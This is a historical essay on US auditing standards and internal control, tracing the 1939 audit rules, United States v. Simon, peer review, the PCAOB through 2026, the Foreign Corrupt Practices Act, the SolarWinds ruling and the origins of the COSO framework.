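The Institute's council adopted new rules in May 1939, before the SEC reported, and members approved a revised version in September. The text appears in the American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948). Where inventories were material, the auditor had to attend the stock-taking and satisfy himself that the client's method of counting worked. Where customers' debts were a significant part of the assets, he had to confirm them by writing to the customers. Both duties applied wherever they were "practicable and reasonable". An auditor who skipped one that was practicable had to say so in his report, even if he had satisfied himself in some other way.

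The Institute conceded little. It maintained that existing practice had been sufficient with very few exceptions, and it justified the change by public demand. It also insisted that an auditor was neither an insurer nor an expert in materials, so watching someone count drums did not mean he vouched for their contents.

The rules as written probably would not have stopped Musica. An auditor could still rely on a letter from an outside custodian to confirm the goods it held, though he had to make further inquiries if the amount was large. Price Waterhouse already had five such letters. Musica also had a typewriter for each dummy company, so he could presumably have forged the customers' replies as well. An auditor who travelled to Canada and asked to see the drugs would have been more likely to catch him.

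In February 1940 the Institute's auditing committee explained that "generally accepted" meant normal, usual or customary. Yet the Institute had acknowledged in 1939 that auditors generally took the two steps only by arrangement with the client, or where a particular case seemed to need them. It had declared the steps customary in order to make them common practice, whereas the five accounting principles of the early 1930s had come from existing practice.

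The committee soon had to apply the rules. A client asked its auditors to examine only the head office and to rely on the company's internal auditors for the branches. The branches held about 60 per cent of the inventories and 90 per cent of the customers' debts, together some 22 per cent of all the assets by the committee's figures. The company was well managed and no one suspected anything wrong, but the committee still told the auditors to give no opinion, not even a qualified one.

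The committee also looked at the statements company officers signed for their auditors. In 1941 it published a survey of 52 accounting firms, many of which asked clients to state in writing that the inventory figures were fair to the best of the signer's knowledge and belief. The firms wanted to remind managers of their responsibility for the accounts. The committee noted that a senior executive who signed for general approval might have no direct knowledge, and might merely assume that subordinates had followed instructions. An officer who signs a Sarbanes-Oxley certification at a large company is in much the same position, which is why the certification also covers disclosure controls.

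### Ten standards

In February 1941 the SEC changed its rule to require that an auditor's certificate state whether the audit complied with "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody had published such standards. The Institute had its two new rules and a 1936 bulletin on how to examine accounts, but these dealt with procedures.

A procedure is something the auditor does, such as attending a stock-take or posting a letter to a customer. A standard is the quality that the work must reach and the purpose it must serve. For example, an auditor can't count the grain in a client's silo, but might measure its depth and calculate the volume, or weigh what leaves. Either way, the standard requires enough good evidence to support an opinion. An auditor can also carry out every procedure and still fall short of the standard, which was roughly the SEC's complaint about Price Waterhouse.

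The war delayed the work, and the Institute's committee did not publish its statement of auditing standards until October 1947. Members approved nine standards in 1948 and added the last in 1949. The table paraphrases each standard and gives an example of a procedure that might help meet it.

| Group | What the auditor must achieve | Example of a procedure |
|---|---|---|
| General | Have adequate training and proficiency | The firm assigns someone who knows the client's industry |
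| General | Keep an independent attitude of mind | Staff sell any shares they own in the client |
| General | Use due professional care | A partner reviews the working papers |
| Field work | Plan the work and supervise assistants | A written programme lists who checks what |
| Field work | Study the client's internal control to decide how much to test | The auditor follows a few purchases from order to payment |
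| Field work | Obtain enough competent evidence for an opinion | The auditor attends the stock-take and writes to debtors |
| Reporting | State whether the accounts follow GAAP | The auditor compares the client's methods with the accounting bulletins |
| Reporting | State whether the client applied the principles consistently with the year before | The auditor compares this year's stock valuation method with last year's |
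| Reporting | Ensure that disclosure is adequate, or say that it is not | The auditor reads the notes against what he found |
| Reporting | Give an opinion on the accounts as a whole, or say why he cannot | The auditor declines an opinion if the client bars him from the warehouse |

For more than six years, auditors signed statements that they had complied with standards no one had written down. This does not seem to have caused a crisis. Most of them came from a few firms with similar training and could have guessed much of what was later written. But the written standards were general enough to leave a lot to judgement, and "due care" is hard to enforce against a professional whose colleagues would have done the same.

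### United States v. Simon

A criminal court had to decide how far following such standards could protect auditors from conviction. In 1962 an affiliate, Valley Commercial, owed Continental Vending Machine Corporation about $3.5 million. Valley had been lending money to Harold Roth, Continental's president, who used it to finance his stock market dealings and could not repay it. Roth put up securities as collateral, but about 80 per cent of them were Continental's own shares and bonds, which would lose value if such a large loan went unpaid.

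A note to the accounts disclosed the loan to Valley and said that marketable securities more than covered the net amount. It did not mention that the money had gone to Roth or that Continental itself had issued most of the securities. Continental collapsed soon after publishing the accounts. The government prosecuted two partners and a senior associate of its auditors, Lybrand, Ross Bros. & Montgomery.

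Eight leading accountants testified for the defence that generally accepted principles and standards did not require more disclosure in the note. The trial judge refused to tell the jury that this settled the matter. He told them to ask whether the accounts as a whole fairly presented Continental's position and, if they did not, whether the accountants had acted in good faith. Compliance with professional standards might be very persuasive evidence but was not necessarily conclusive. One jury could not agree, and a second convicted all three in 1968. The federal appeals court in New York upheld the convictions in 1969. The men paid fines of $5,000 to $7,000, and President Nixon pardoned them in 1972.

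Judge Henry Friendly's opinion for the appeals court in Simon was narrower than the idea lawyers often cite it for, that following the rules is no defence. He thought the jury need not accept the experts' view of what was material, at least when the experts could point to no specific rule and relied only on the need for honest judgement. On the jury's view of the evidence, the defendants also knew that the president was using the company's money for himself. An accountant who discloses exactly what a precise rule requires, and knows of nothing worse, is in a much stronger position. Simon suggests that a general standard protects someone who signs in good faith but gives little protection to someone who knows of a fact that would change the reader's mind. In 1975 the Institute gave auditors specific guidance on dealings between a company and its insiders, which made it harder for later defendants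 to argue that the profession had given none.

### The expectation gap

Meanwhile, the public had assumed that auditors looked for fraud. In 1973 the insurance group Equity Funding collapsed after employees had invented tens of thousands of life insurance policies and used a computer to produce the records. The following year the Institute appointed a commission under Manuel Cohen, a former SEC chairman, to examine auditors' responsibilities. Moussalli summarises the commission's 1978 conclusion as an "expectations gap" between what auditors did and what the public expected of them.

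The Cohen Commission found the public's expectations of auditors largely reasonable and mostly blamed the profession for not meeting them. It thought an audit should give reasonable assurance that material fraud had not distorted the accounts, and it wanted an audit report that ordinary readers could understand. The Institute handed auditing standards to a new Auditing Standards Board in 1978 but took another ten years to act on the substance of these recommendations.

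In April 1988 the board issued nine statements together. One required auditors to design the audit to give reasonable assurance of detecting errors and frauds that were material to the accounts. Earlier guidance had told them to search for these within the inherent limits of an audit, which left more room for excuses. Another statement required them to consider in every audit whether there was substantial doubt that the company would survive the next year. A third rewrote the standard report to state that managers were responsible for the accounts, that the auditor had tested only a sample of the evidence, and that the auditor offered reasonable assurance. The ten standards changed little. Most of the change was in what auditors had to do to meet them and what they told the public about it.

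### Firms that inspected each other

The standards would matter little if auditors could safely ignore them. A state board could take away a licence, but it supervised thousands of local practitioners and had little capacity to investigate the audit of a national company. The Institute could expel a member, but the member could keep practising. The SEC could bar an accountant from appearing before it, which could nearly end the career of an auditor of listed companies. It used this power sparingly, and published about twenty disciplinary cases against accountants and firms in its accounting releases between 1937 and 1968.

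In 1976 congressional inquiries recommended that the government take over standard-setting and regulate auditors more closely. The Institute responded the next year by creating the SEC Practice Section, a voluntary group for firms that audited public companies. Every three years, another accounting firm would review how each member firm controlled the quality of its work, and a Public Oversight Board of prominent outsiders would oversee the reviewers. In 1987 the Institute's members voted to require any member who audited listed companies to work for a firm that belonged to the section.

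Peer review probably did some good, particularly in smaller firms that had never written down their quality controls. But a large firm's reviewer was usually a competitor that would itself need a reviewer later, and none of the largest firms ever failed a review. Reviewers left out audits under litigation, the ones the public most wanted examined. The Public Oversight Board could not punish anybody, and it was funded by the firms' dues. When the SEC asked the Board in 2000 to check whether firms were obeying the rules on independence, the Institute refused to pay for the work.

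Consulting fees added to the doubts. In 1978 the SEC began requiring companies to disclose how much they paid their auditors for other services, but it later withdrew the rule, as Moussalli notes. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Around the time of Enron's bankruptcy, Deloitte & Touche gave Andersen a clean peer review without examining the Enron audit. In January 2002 the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, proposed a new oversight body without consulting the Public Oversight Board, which then voted to dissolve itself.

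Doron thinks the trouble began decades earlier. He argues that as the Institute grew into an effective national body, it also became a trade association that defended its members' markets, so professionalisation itself damaged the profession's credibility. His evidence stops in 1962, so it can't establish what went wrong with peer review, but his argument fits what happened in 2000 quite well.

### The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board

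The Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved the job of setting and enforcing audit standards for public companies from the profession to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB has five members, of whom exactly two must be or have been CPAs. A firm must register with it before auditing a public company. The PCAOB sets the auditing standards, inspects the firms (every year if they have more than 100 public clients, otherwise at least every three years) and can fine them or end their registration. Its funding comes mainly from a compulsory fee on public companies. The SEC appoints its members and must approve its standards and budget. In 2010 the Supreme Court allowed the PCAOB to continue but struck down the limits on the SEC's power to dismiss its members.

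In April 2003 the PCAOB adopted the Institute's existing auditing standards, including the ten, as its interim standards. With the SEC's approval, rules that had started as a voluntary body's response to a scandal became binding under federal law. The PCAOB had begun work only that January and had not had time to write a complete set of its own. It issued its first new standards in 2004, including one on auditing internal control, and has since rewritten most of the old ones. In 2024 it merged the general standards into one new standard.

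The PCAOB's position has been less secure since 2025. That May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and moved its duties to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision because it did not fit the rules for budget bills. The chair, Erica Williams, left in July at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. In January 2026 the SEC cut the PCAOB's budget by 9.4 per cent to $362.1 million, and the chair's pay by 52 per cent, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). Days later the SEC appointed three new members and a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent forty years at the audit firm EY, according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026).

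The SEC also advertised in March for managers of a new enforcement group to pursue breaches of auditing standards. The National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) inferred that the SEC might be taking over as the main enforcer for auditors. It cited a complaint by the SEC's chief accountant that firms "slow roll" PCAOB cases, which the law keeps confidential until they end. The SEC has not announced such a transfer, and the PCAOB's activity since then suggests otherwise. On 30 September a federal court in Washington ruled for the PCAOB in a challenge by two anonymous auditors it was disciplining (Plotnick, 2026, *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*). In November the PCAOB moved to revoke the registration of 97 firms, the largest such group in its history according to O'Bannon (2026, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*). Days later it set up five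 enforcement units for strategic risk, super intelligence, global network firms, non-affiliated firms and international (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). However, in August it had planned to close the office that represented investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

The PCAOB's inspections are changing more than its legal powers. Its quality control standard, QC 1000, requires each firm to design a system for catching its own bad audits and to report on it every year. The PCAOB had already postponed the standard by a year, to 15 December 2026, and Hagy (2026) still gave that date in August in *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*. Logothetis then asked which parts were unnecessary, and the SEC approved amendments on 2 November. Vien, in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, reports that inspectors will concentrate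 less on individual audits and more on these systems. Peer reviewers also concentrated on systems, and they passed Andersen. Using PCAOB inspectors is an improvement because they do not work for a rival firm, but a system can look sound on paper while a particular audit goes badly wrong.

The PCAOB is also still revising what auditors must do. In 2026, it published its standard-setting agenda for public comment for the first time (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*). It had inspected audits for more than twenty years without a formal definition of audit quality. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026) reports that George Botic, acting chair until February, asked commenters whether the PCAOB should adopt one to judge audits against.

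## How did internal control turn from an auditor's aid into a legal duty?

Internal control began as a way to save auditors work. An outside auditor tests only a sample of a company's transactions, and can safely test fewer if the company's own staff already check each other's work. A leading American textbook gave this advice in 1917, as Mock and Turner (1981) recount in *Internal accounting control evaluation and auditor judgment*.

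Suppose a company pays 10,000 supplier invoices a year. If one clerk orders the goods, approves the invoices and signs the cheques, he can easily pay himself, and a careful auditor might trace 300 payments back to delivery records. If a different person does each task, and the auditor tests 50 payments and finds all three signatures on every one, the auditor might trace only another 100. The company with one clerk pays a larger audit fee, but it has broken no rule.

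### Three definitions

The Institute first defined "internal check and control" in 1936, as the measures a company takes to safeguard its cash and other assets and to check the clerical accuracy of its bookkeeping. It had in mind matters such as who opens the mail and who prepares the payroll. After the McKesson & Robbins fraud, it required auditors to review these measures, and the standards its members approved in 1948 called for a "proper study and evaluation" of them.

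A year later the auditing committee of the American Institute of Accountants widened the term in *Internal control* (1949) to include everything a business does to safeguard its assets, check its accounting data, "promote operational efficiency, and encourage adherence to prescribed managerial policies". This covered staff training, time-and-motion studies and the inspection of goods on the production line. The committee warned that it offered no formula for measuring a particular system's effectiveness because the problem was too complex.

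Hay (1993), in *Internal control*, notes that the wide definition matched the management theory of the time, and that businesses had grown too large and complicated for auditors to test everything. But the Institute's members had agreed to evaluate internal control when the term meant controls over cash and bookkeeping, and now it seemed to include factory inspectors. In 1957 two critics warned that the definition misled people about how much auditors were responsible for and could increase auditors' legal liability. Paul Grady, who had chaired the committee in 1949, defended it. The definition probably made little difference to daily work, since a 1952 survey suggested that firms were not applying it.

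In 1958 the committee divided internal control in two. *Accounting controls* mainly protected assets and kept the financial records reliable. *Administrative controls* mainly promoted efficiency and made staff follow company policy, and usually affected the records only indirectly. Matching invoices to deliveries is an accounting control, and inspecting goods for faults is an administrative one. Auditors had to evaluate the accounting controls but normally did not have to evaluate the administrative ones.

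The committee revised the wording again in 1972. Administrative control now meant the procedures and records behind management's decisions to authorise transactions. Accounting control meant the procedures and records for safeguarding assets and keeping financial records reliable, which should give reasonable assurance of four things the committee listed. Under this wording, an auditor looking at the purchase of a warehouse should ask whether the buyer had the authority to make it and whether the company recorded the price correctly, but need not ask whether the purchase was wise. According to Hay, some experts thought the committee mainly wanted to shrink the auditor's job further, while another thought an auditor would still have to look at every control to see whether it affected the accounts.

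Auditors preferred narrow definitions partly out of self-interest, because an investor who lost money could sue them over anything they were supposed to have evaluated. The preference was also justified, because accountants have no special skill in judging a training programme. Auditors also knew that even accounting controls could fail. In its 1971 model report, the Institute warned readers that employees can collude, managers can override a procedure, and a system that works this year may not work next year.

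In 1972 the Institute let auditors give a conclusion on whether an organisation's procedures were adequate if a government agency, such as one that made grants, had set criteria "in reasonable detail and in terms susceptible to objective application". Ordinary companies had no such criteria.

### The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act

The Watergate investigations of the 1970s turned up illegal corporate payments, and further inquiries found that more than 400 companies had made questionable or illegal payments, at home and abroad, totalling over $300 million. That averages perhaps $750,000 per company, which is often too little to be material for a large one. An auditor could therefore miss a bribe and still be right that the accounts were fair.

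But a bribe needs a source of money. An executive who wants to pay a foreign minister $500,000 has to record the payment as something else, such as a consultant's fee, or draw it from a fund that the company keeps off its books. So when Congress made it a crime to bribe foreign officials, in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, it also gave companies with registered securities two accounting duties, whether or not they did any business abroad. They must keep books and records that accurately and fairly reflect their transactions "in reasonable detail", and they must have a system of internal accounting controls that gives reasonable assurances that four objectives are met. Congress copied those objectives almost word for word from the Institute's 1972 definition.

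| Objective in the 1977 Act | Example of a control that serves it |
|---|---|
| Staff carry out transactions as management has authorised, generally or specifically | Buyers may spend up to $10,000 on their own authority, and the finance director signs for anything larger |
| The company records transactions so that it can prepare accounts under GAAP and keep track of its assets | Every sale gets a numbered invoice, and a clerk looks for gaps in the numbers each week |
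| Only people whom management has authorised have access to assets | Two named employees must open the vault together |
| The company compares its records with its actual assets at reasonable intervals and acts on any difference | Employees who do not run the warehouse count the stock each quarter and investigate what is missing |

Borrowing the list made sense because accountants already knew what the words meant. In 1972 the list defined how far an auditor had to look, and a company that fell short would get a longer audit, but after 1977 such a company was breaking federal law. The Institute had never needed to say how much assurance was enough to satisfy a law, because an auditor who found weak controls could always test more.

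The SEC then adopted rules that prohibited anyone from falsifying a company's books and prohibited officers and directors from making materially misleading statements to its accountants. The rules did not yet require anyone to sign a statement about controls.

### The report that companies did not have to make

On 30 April 1979 the SEC proposed that management publish a statement on the company's internal accounting controls, and that an independent accountant examine and report on that statement. Congress enacted much the same scheme twenty-three years later, in section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley.

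Companies objected that the statement would amount to declaring that they were obeying the 1977 Act. A manager who disclosed inadequate controls would be confessing to a violation, and critics suspected that the SEC wanted the statements for that purpose. They had some grounds, since the SEC's chairman, Harold Williams (1980), described the proposals in his *Opening Statement* as partly a response to the Act's accounting provisions. Companies also objected to paying accountants for the extra examination.

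The accountants weren't ready either. The SEC staff memorandum *Reports by Accountants on Internal Accounting Control* (1979), written eight months after the proposal, shows that the Institute's Auditing Standards Board was only then about to publish a draft standard for giving an opinion on a company's controls. If the SEC had adopted its rules quickly, auditors would have had to give these opinions before they had a settled way to form them.

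The SEC withdrew the proposal in 1980, saying that companies were making good progress with voluntary reports. It left the matter to the private sector, and the research foundation of the financial executives' association responded with a study of internal control (Sinnett, *Does internal control improve operations and prevent fraud?*).

In *Sarbanes-Oxley and Public Reporting on Internal Control*, Gupta, Weirich and Turner (2013) answer the complaint that Congress wrote section 404 in haste by tracing the debate over public control reports back to McKesson & Robbins. They are right that the idea was old, but decades of debate about whether to publish an assessment don't show that people had agreed on how to make one.

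Mock and Turner's own research suggests that auditors still differed widely. They gave auditors the same case and asked each one how large a sample to test. When the evidence about the controls improved, the auditors rightly relied on them more and tested less, but their sample sizes and reasons varied a great deal. An earlier study by Edward Joyce had found that auditors might agree about the quality of a company's controls and still disagree about what audit work to do. This evidence is indirect, because neither study examined whether the controls were good enough for the 1977 Act, but it does not suggest that a company could have predicted one accountant's opinion from another's.

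### The coin dealer

In 1983 a federal court in Georgia applied the new duty to World-Wide Coin Investments, an Atlanta dealer in rare coins and bullion. Joseph Hale, a former bank examiner and auditor, took control of the company in July 1979, when it had more than $2 million in assets and over 40 employees. By August 1981 it had less than $500,000 in assets and three employees.

Hale got rid of the chief financial officer and hired a bookkeeper whose experience was at a private lumber company. Staff left the coin vault open and unguarded all day. Every employee could use presigned cheques for any amount, and more than 100 cheques bounced. One salesperson could appraise a coin, buy it with a cheque he alone had drawn, count it into stock, value it and sell it. The company wrote about $1.7 million in cheques to Hale, his other businesses or cash, with no documents to show why. Hale also sold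 the company commemorative medals for 300,000 new shares. He valued the medals at $225,000, including $195,000 for the bronze ones, but the best later offer for those was about $19,500.

*SEC v. World-Wide Coin Investments, Ltd* was the first case under the accounting provisions that the SEC took through a trial; most earlier cases had settled. The judge, Vining (1983), complained that the Act had "no specific standards by which to evaluate the sufficiency of controls". He thought courts should limit any ruling to the facts of the case, because knowledgeable people could reach totally different conclusions about the same system.

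The judge inferred six requirements from the Act, four of which restate its objectives. The other two are that a company should have reliable and supervised staff, and that it should give record-keeping, custody of assets, authorisation and operations to different people. The Institute's 1949 report had listed much the same two points among the characteristics of a satisfactory system, so the judge was filling the gap in the statute with what accountants already thought.

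The defendants argued that the SEC had to prove they had meant to break the law. Vining found no such requirement in the Act, and no exemption for small amounts. Some groups had unsuccessfully asked Congress to limit the record-keeping duty to material errors. The defendants also argued that a proper control system would have bankrupted a company of that size. Vining accepted that the phrase "reasonable assurances" lets a company weigh costs against benefits, and that a small company may need less than a large one. But he thought the argument would probably fail for managers who had ignored their auditors' warnings and whose lack of controls had nearly destroyed the company.

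The auditors' warnings mattered a lot in this case. One audit firm wrote to Hale in November 1979 to list the weaknesses. A second firm listed more in August 1980 and refused to give any opinion on that year's accounts. When the second firm offered to go with the company to the SEC, Floyd Seibert, a director and the only member of the company's audit committee, said he would rather take his chances. The judge had no framework to apply, but he had both firms' letters, which complained about unseparated duties and missing documents.

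World-Wide Coin shows that a court can enforce a vague control duty against a company with almost no controls. The case gave little guidance to a company with most of the usual controls and a few gaps, because almost everyone would agree that leaving a vault unguarded is a control failure.

### Prudent officials

The decision alarmed companies because the Act seemed to make careless bookkeeping illegal, whatever the amount, and possibly criminal. In the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988, Congress limited criminal liability under the accounting provisions to people who knowingly circumvented or failed to implement a system of internal accounting controls, or knowingly falsified the books. The SEC could still bring civil cases without proving intent.

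Congress also defined "reasonable assurances" and "reasonable detail" as the level that "would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". The legislators who negotiated the final text explained that they did not expect unrealistic precision and that a company could consider the cost of compliance.

The new definition helps in clear-cut cases. An officer who finds a $40 error in the petty cash need not worry, because no prudent person would spend thousands of dollars to prevent it. In harder cases, the officer has to find out what controls prudent officials use, and in 1988 nobody had written that down in a form that most companies accepted. The COSO framework was published four years later.

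Also in 1988, after the Treadway Commission's report on fraudulent accounts, the Institute replaced its narrow definition with a broader concept, the "internal control structure", which covered the policies and procedures that give reasonable assurance of meeting a company's objectives. But Congress had left the four objectives in the statute unchanged, so the law still used the auditors' 1972 wording.

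### SolarWinds

The age of that wording mattered when the SEC tried to apply it to computer security. SolarWinds sells network management software to companies and government agencies. In 2020 it emerged that hackers, whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence, had hidden malicious code in its updates. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. It accused them of misleading investors about the company's security and claimed that poor security was itself a failure of internal accounting controls.

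The second claim relied on the third objective in the table, that only authorised people should have access to assets. The SEC argued that the company's source code and databases were among its most important assets, and that weak passwords and loose access rights had exposed them. Read on its own, the objective seems to cover source code and databases, since a thief can steal them as well as physical assets.

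According to Debevoise's *Internal Accounting Controls Claim Rejected in SolarWinds Case* (2024), no federal court had ruled on this theory before the SolarWinds case, although the printing company R.R. Donnelley had paid $2.125 million to settle a similar charge. On 18 July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected the theory and dismissed most of the SEC's case. He held that the phrase "internal accounting controls" refers to a company's financial accounting and does not cover cybersecurity controls. He pointed out that the SEC's reading would let it regulate padlocks on storage sheds and safety measures at water parks.

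The judge also dismissed a claim about disclosure controls, the procedures for getting important information to executives. SolarWinds had a system for ranking security incidents, and its staff had ranked some wrongly. The judge did not think those mistakes proved the system itself was deficient.

But he let the SEC go ahead with a fraud claim about a security statement on the company's website, which was specific about matters such as passwords and access to its systems. The SEC could argue that the statement was false by comparing what the company had said about its passwords with the passwords its staff used, without needing a general standard of good cybersecurity. That comparison needs a specific statement, and a court has much less to check when a company says only that its security is "adequate."

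In July 2025 the parties told the court that they had agreed a settlement in principle, subject to approval by the SEC's commissioners. The commissioners never approved it, and on 20 November the SEC dropped the whole case, including the fraud claim, and gave up the right to bring it again. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the filing does not explain what had changed. The SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) cites the 2024 ruling and the agency's discretion, and adds that the decision "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case". The SEC's public announcement, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), quotes the stipulation on discretion and other cases but does not mention the ruling.

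Therefore, no appeals court reviewed Engelmayer's reading of the statute, and other judges are free to disagree with it. For now, though, a regulator that wants to require companies to control something other than their accounts would be unwise to rely on the 1977 Act.

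## What did the COSO framework settle, and who used it before 2002?

The 1977 Act made weak accounting controls illegal, but nobody had written down how a company could tell whether its own were good enough. The COSO framework of 1992 was the first answer that most accountants accepted. It came from five private bodies of accountants, auditors and finance executives, which had begun by asking why companies published false accounts.

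### The Treadway Commission

In 1985 the Institute and four other bodies set up the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting. The other four represented accounting professors, financial executives, internal auditors and management accountants. Its chairman was James Treadway, a former SEC commissioner who had become general counsel of the stockbroker Paine Webber. The six commissioners were formally independent of the sponsors, though two had chaired a sponsoring body.

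The Treadway Commission's *Report of the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (1987) examined 119 SEC cases against companies and their managers from 1981 to 1986, and 42 cases against accountants. In a large majority of the company cases, top managers such as the chief executive were responsible. The controls that the 1977 Act required mostly governed routine transactions by junior staff, so they could stop a clerk from paying himself but not a chief executive from telling the clerk what to record.

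Fraudulent reporting seldom began with outright fraud. A chief executive under pressure to increase sales might have the shipping department work late at the end of a quarter, then delay recording returned goods, and finally record sales that no customer had authorised. The commission could not establish how common fraudulent reporting was. SEC cases amounted to well under 1 per cent of the reports companies filed, but the head of the agency that insures bank deposits thought management fraud had contributed to a third of bank failures.

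The commission also reported that about 85 per cent of all public companies had an audit committee, against 69 per cent of the companies in the fraud cases. The second figure leaves out 39 companies that probably had no committee but whose status the staff could not confirm. Counting them as having none would reduce the figure to about 46 per cent. Many of them had only recently sold shares to the public, though, so the gap may reflect the companies' youth as much as any effect of audit committees.

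Two of the commission's 49 recommendations led towards Sarbanes-Oxley. One was that the SEC should require an annual management report, signed by the chief executive and the chief accounting or financial officer, assessing the company's internal controls. The SEC had withdrawn a similar proposal in 1980 to give voluntary reporting a chance, and the commissioners thought seven years was long enough. The other recommendation was that the five sponsors should develop a "common reference point" on internal control, because accountants, managers and internal auditors sometimes disagreed about whether a particular system was adequate.

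The commissioners thought managers could sign the report before the reference point existed. They wrote that managers need not measure their controls against an exact standard, and could limit themselves to material matters and weigh the cost of controls. The SEC proposed a management report again in 1988 but never adopted it. Richard Steinberg, who led the team that wrote the COSO framework, explained in the SEC Historical Society's *COSO at 30 Years* (2015) that companies had objected to the cost and to the lack of a clear way to decide what "effective" meant. He added that finance chiefs and auditors feared liability for a statement they could not check against any standard.

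### A thousand contributors and one accounting firm

The sponsors stayed together as the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, or COSO. After a formal tender, they hired the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand to write the framework. The firm began in August 1989, expecting the work to take about a year, and finished in September 1992.

An advisory council that included executives from IBM, AT&T and Shell Oil guided the work, and more than a thousand people contributed through interviews, questionnaires, workshops and field tests. Steinberg recalled that business executives disagreed widely about what internal control was. The consultation was partly meant to win their acceptance, and Coopers & Lybrand hoped the result would become a standard. Steinberg's team also thought the SEC or Congress might one day require companies to report on their controls, and wanted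 to have a basis for those reports ready.

The authors defined internal control as a process that a company's directors, managers and other staff carry out to get reasonable assurance of meeting their objectives. They grouped those objectives into three categories:

- effective and efficient operations
- reliable financial reporting
- compliance with laws and regulations

The COSO framework divided internal control into five components: the control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. The Institute's 1988 auditing standard had used three: the control environment, the accounting system, and control procedures. The framework therefore also covered looking for risks and checking that the controls still operate.

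Near the end of the project, a member of the advisory council asked how the objectives and components fit together. Steinberg drew a cube on a flip chart, with the objectives along the top, the components down the front and parts of the business along the side. The council's chairman said that if the cube went into the report, the council would recommend that COSO accept it.

### January's sales in December

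Suppose a maker of machine tools closes its books on 31 December, and its chief executive has told investors to expect sales of $100 million. By 27 December the company has sold $97 million, and it holds another $3 million of orders that customers want delivered in January. Under GAAP those sales belong to January. Booking them in December at a 30 per cent margin would raise the year's profit by $900,000, or 10 per cent if the company would otherwise have earned $9 million. The company would also start the new year $3 million short, so its managers would be more tempted to do the same next December.

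An assessor using the framework would look at all five components:

1. The *control environment* is the setting in which people work, including the example their bosses set. The assessor asks whether the chief executive's bonus depends on reaching $100 million, whether the audit committee asks awkward questions, and what happened to the last person who refused to book a sale.
2. In its *risk assessment*, the company should have identified the last week of December as the likeliest time for a false sale.
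3. *Control activities* are the specific checks. The invoicing system might reject any sale without a carrier's receipt, and someone outside the sales department might compare the last fifty invoices of the year with their delivery dates.
4. *Information and communication* concerns who knows what. The warehouse manager may know that three crates have gone to a rented shed instead of a customer, and the accounts department needs to hear about it. Sales staff need to know that a private promise to take the goods back can mean there has been no sale.
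5. *Monitoring* means checking that the rest works. In February the internal auditors could look for a rush of returned goods and cancelled invoices, and find out how any false sale got past the checks.

An auditor of the 1970s would have concentrated on the third component. But the receipt rule may not help if the chief executive tells the invoice clerk to enter the sales by hand. The framework gives so much weight to senior management because the Treadway Commission had repeatedly found this kind of override.

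### When is control "effective"?

Under the 1992 framework, internal control is effective if all five components are present and functioning. An assessor judges this as of a particular date and separately for each category of objectives, so a badly run factory can still have effective control over its financial reporting. The framework calls the conclusion a subjective judgement and allows strength in one component to partly make up for weakness in another.

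Suppose the machine-tool maker's invoice checks work and its internal auditors are thorough, but the chief executive dismissed the last finance director for refusing to book a sale early. One assessor might conclude that the control environment has failed, while another might think the internal auditors make up for it. The framework gives both assessors the same vocabulary and list of things to examine, but no way to settle the disagreement. Even so, the framework is much better than what the court had in the World-Wide Coin case.

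Some critics wanted more detail. IRMI's *Why the COSO Frameworks Need Improvement* objects to the tables COSO offered for matching controls to objectives, because the tables rest on abstract models of a business. A step such as "raise a bill" may in practice involve half a dozen computer systems, and a missing control between two of them would not show up in the table.

### The hole in the fence

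The General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, thought the framework was too weak on protecting assets and on reporting to the public.

The first complaint was about how the COSO framework classified controls. It treated a fence around the stock, or a gatekeeper who checks paperwork, mainly as a control over operations rather than financial reporting. Suppose thieves take $1 million of goods through a hole in the fence. If the company counts its stock at the year end and records the loss, its accounts are accurate, and its managers could report that control over financial reporting was effective. But the 1977 Act required companies to restrict access to their assets, so a company could publish a favourable report on its controls while violating the Act.

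COSO retreated from the Treadway Commission's position on public reporting. It published a volume on how to word a report to outsiders but left companies to decide whether to issue one.

In 1994 COSO issued an addendum that showed companies how to extend their reports to cover theft and other unauthorised use of assets, though publishing a report remained voluntary. It was unclear whether internal control over financial reporting covered such losses until 2003, when the SEC included their prevention or timely detection in its definition, saying this would avoid differing interpretations.

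### Canada and Britain

Canadian and British accountants soon wrote guidance of their own. The Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants published *Guidance on Control* in 1995, with twenty criteria covering purpose, commitment, capability, and monitoring and learning. It put more weight than COSO on whether employees understand and share the organisation's aims. In 1999 a working party under Nigel Turnbull wrote guidance for the boards of companies listed in London. It asked directors to review all their controls, including those over operations and legal compliance, at least once a year and to tell shareholders that they had done so, but it did not require them to say whether the controls were effective. British directors therefore reported on a wider range of controls than American executives later would, but made a much weaker commitment.

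### The 1990s: auditors, textbooks and banks

The Institute adopted COSO's definition of internal control in its auditing standards in 1995, and the main auditing textbooks took up the framework, so new auditors learned it as students. Companies were slower to adopt it. Larry Rittenberg, an accounting professor who later chaired COSO, admitted in the Society's 2015 discussion that the framework had less effect in the 1990s than its sponsors had hoped. He thought accountants who were used to checking transactions found the framework rather unstructured.

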